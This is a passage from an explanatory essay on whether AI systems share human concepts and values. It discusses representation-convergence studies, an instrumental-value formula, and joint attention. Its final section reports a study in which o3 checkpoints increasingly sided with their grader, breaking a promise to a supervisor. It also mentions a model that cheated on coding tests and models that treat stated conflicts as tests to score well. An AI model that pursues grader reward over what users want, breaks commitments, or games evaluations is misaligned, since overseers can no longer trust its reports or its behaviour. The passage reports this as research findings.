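Gröger and colleagues concluded that models agree only about near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) challenged this by testing for agreement across the whole collection. For each model, the researchers connected all the items into a single network using the shortest possible links, then checked whether two models linked the same pairs. After the same kind of correction, more capable models generally agreed more on these links too, but models agreed much less on how long the links were. So models seem to converge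 on which things are related, but not on exactly how similar they are.

The most serious challenge concerns fine detail. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with far more items to choose from.

| Items to choose from | Match among the ten nearest | Match for the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

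In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model given a photo of a car can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Some decline in agreement is natural as the collection grows, but agreement was much more stable between models trained on the same kind of data. Agreement between vision and language models held up when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

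People's values often depend on fine distinctions. Someone who runs a care home wants the residents to be content, not sedated, although they can look calm either way. A model that learned only from pictures might not distinguish the two. A language model has a considerable advantage because it learned from people's own descriptions, and current models can readily explain the difference. They therefore probably have a usable match for most concepts that people can put into words.

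The convergence studies support that conclusion only indirectly, since they mostly compare models with each other. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovered a shared space from different people's brain data, but that is evidence about what people have in common with each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similarity alone does not determine what a representation is about. For example, two models could group the residents identically because both were tracking calmness.

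### Inferring values from other values

Even a machine with all the right concepts would have to predict how people value things it has never seen them react to. De Font-Reaulx (2023) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* and argues that people solve it routinely. For example, you can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if you have never seen them react to one. You infer this from other things they presumably value, such as staying healthy.

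The argument is that many values are instrumental, meaning that people value one thing because they expect it to bring about another. De Font-Reaulx expresses the value of an outcome o like this:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of a further outcome x:

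Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is then −5 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so the impact of being vaccinated is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she dislikes injections enough to subtract 2, vaccination is worth 13 to her. If she believed the vaccine did nothing, its impact would be 0 and its total value −2, so she would refuse it, even though she would dislike flu just as much.

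A machine that understood this structure could predict how Miriam would feel about a new vaccine or an unprecedented epidemic. It would need only some knowledge of her beliefs and her more basic values, not a history with her. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what the machine should do when a person's beliefs are false, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

The method works less well for the distant genocide. A scorpion threatens the stranger's health, but the happiness of someone you will never meet may not contribute to anything else you value. If you care about that person, it is probably for their own sake. That concern then belongs in r(o), and the formula can't derive it from your other values. A machine would have to learn it some other way, most easily from what people say.

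### What joint attention can settle

If a care worker and a robot are both watching a resident, and the worker says "she's content", joint attention can settle which resident the worker means. It can't settle reference to a person neither of them will ever meet, or to a genocide that the worker hopes will never happen. Words can refer to absent things, so the person ranking the worlds could say "I don't want genocides even if nobody hears about them" to correct the mistake that the pictures made more likely. That works only if the machine already has a suitable concept of genocide.

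A person and an AI system can agree on every case they have seen and still differ on new ones. A thumbs-up on a medical answer, for example, could be for its accuracy or its tone. If every contented resident is calm and every discontented one is agitated, the robot may have learned to detect calmness, and nobody would notice until it met someone who was sedated. De Font-Reaulx argues more formally that a machine's estimate of someone's values can be correct for every outcome that person has been able to communicate and still be wrong about all the others.

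Joint attention would help more if the worker chose cases that separate the two concepts, such as a resident who is calm but miserable. The worker would have to think of the distinction first, or the robot would have to notice that both concepts fit every case so far and ask which one the worker meant.

Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must mostly work out the possible meanings before they hear the word. If so, joint attention helps a learner choose among concepts it already has. A machine that lacks the right concept might not learn it from any number of shared examples.

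### When the model follows the grader

A model can accurately represent what a person wants and still pursue something else. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This could lead the model to pursue whatever the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want. Most of the time, nobody could tell the difference, because graders usually reward roughly what developers want.

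Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, which describe a world where the grader rewards one thing and the developers want the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model under test on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
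3. They gave both copies the same task. If their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model was siding with the grader.

The documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing. Some documents covered harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and others covered honesty.

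Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise if the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
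|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The results on coding style were similar. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and developers, changed comparatively little.

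In one example, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership considered any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and broke its promise. It had correctly represented what the developers wanted, but it did something else. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a particular party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests during another group's training. On one measure of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33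 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86.

The rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and is weak evidence about the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The method also depends on the documents' descriptions of graders, users and developers matching the model's own concepts. Højmark and colleagues think they match because they consider these roles "natural abstractions" that are useful for any capable model to represent.

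The natural abstraction hypothesis may be less reassuring than it first appears, because the pressures that give a model an accurate concept of what people want may also give it an accurate concept of what its grader rewards. Developers who want to state a goal in ordinary words and have the model interpret it as they intended need training to tie the model's behaviour to the first concept. But a model that pursues either one gets the same score whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so training favours neither. If the grader makes a mistake, training favours pursuing what the grader rewards over what people want.

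Asking more questions or building more common ground with people would not stop a model from aiming to please its grader, because the model can use a better understanding of people to predict what the grader will accept. Developers need tests in which the grader's preferences differ from those of the users it represents. These tests are getting harder to run because some models already recognise an openly stated conflict as a test and side with the users, expecting that answer to score well.
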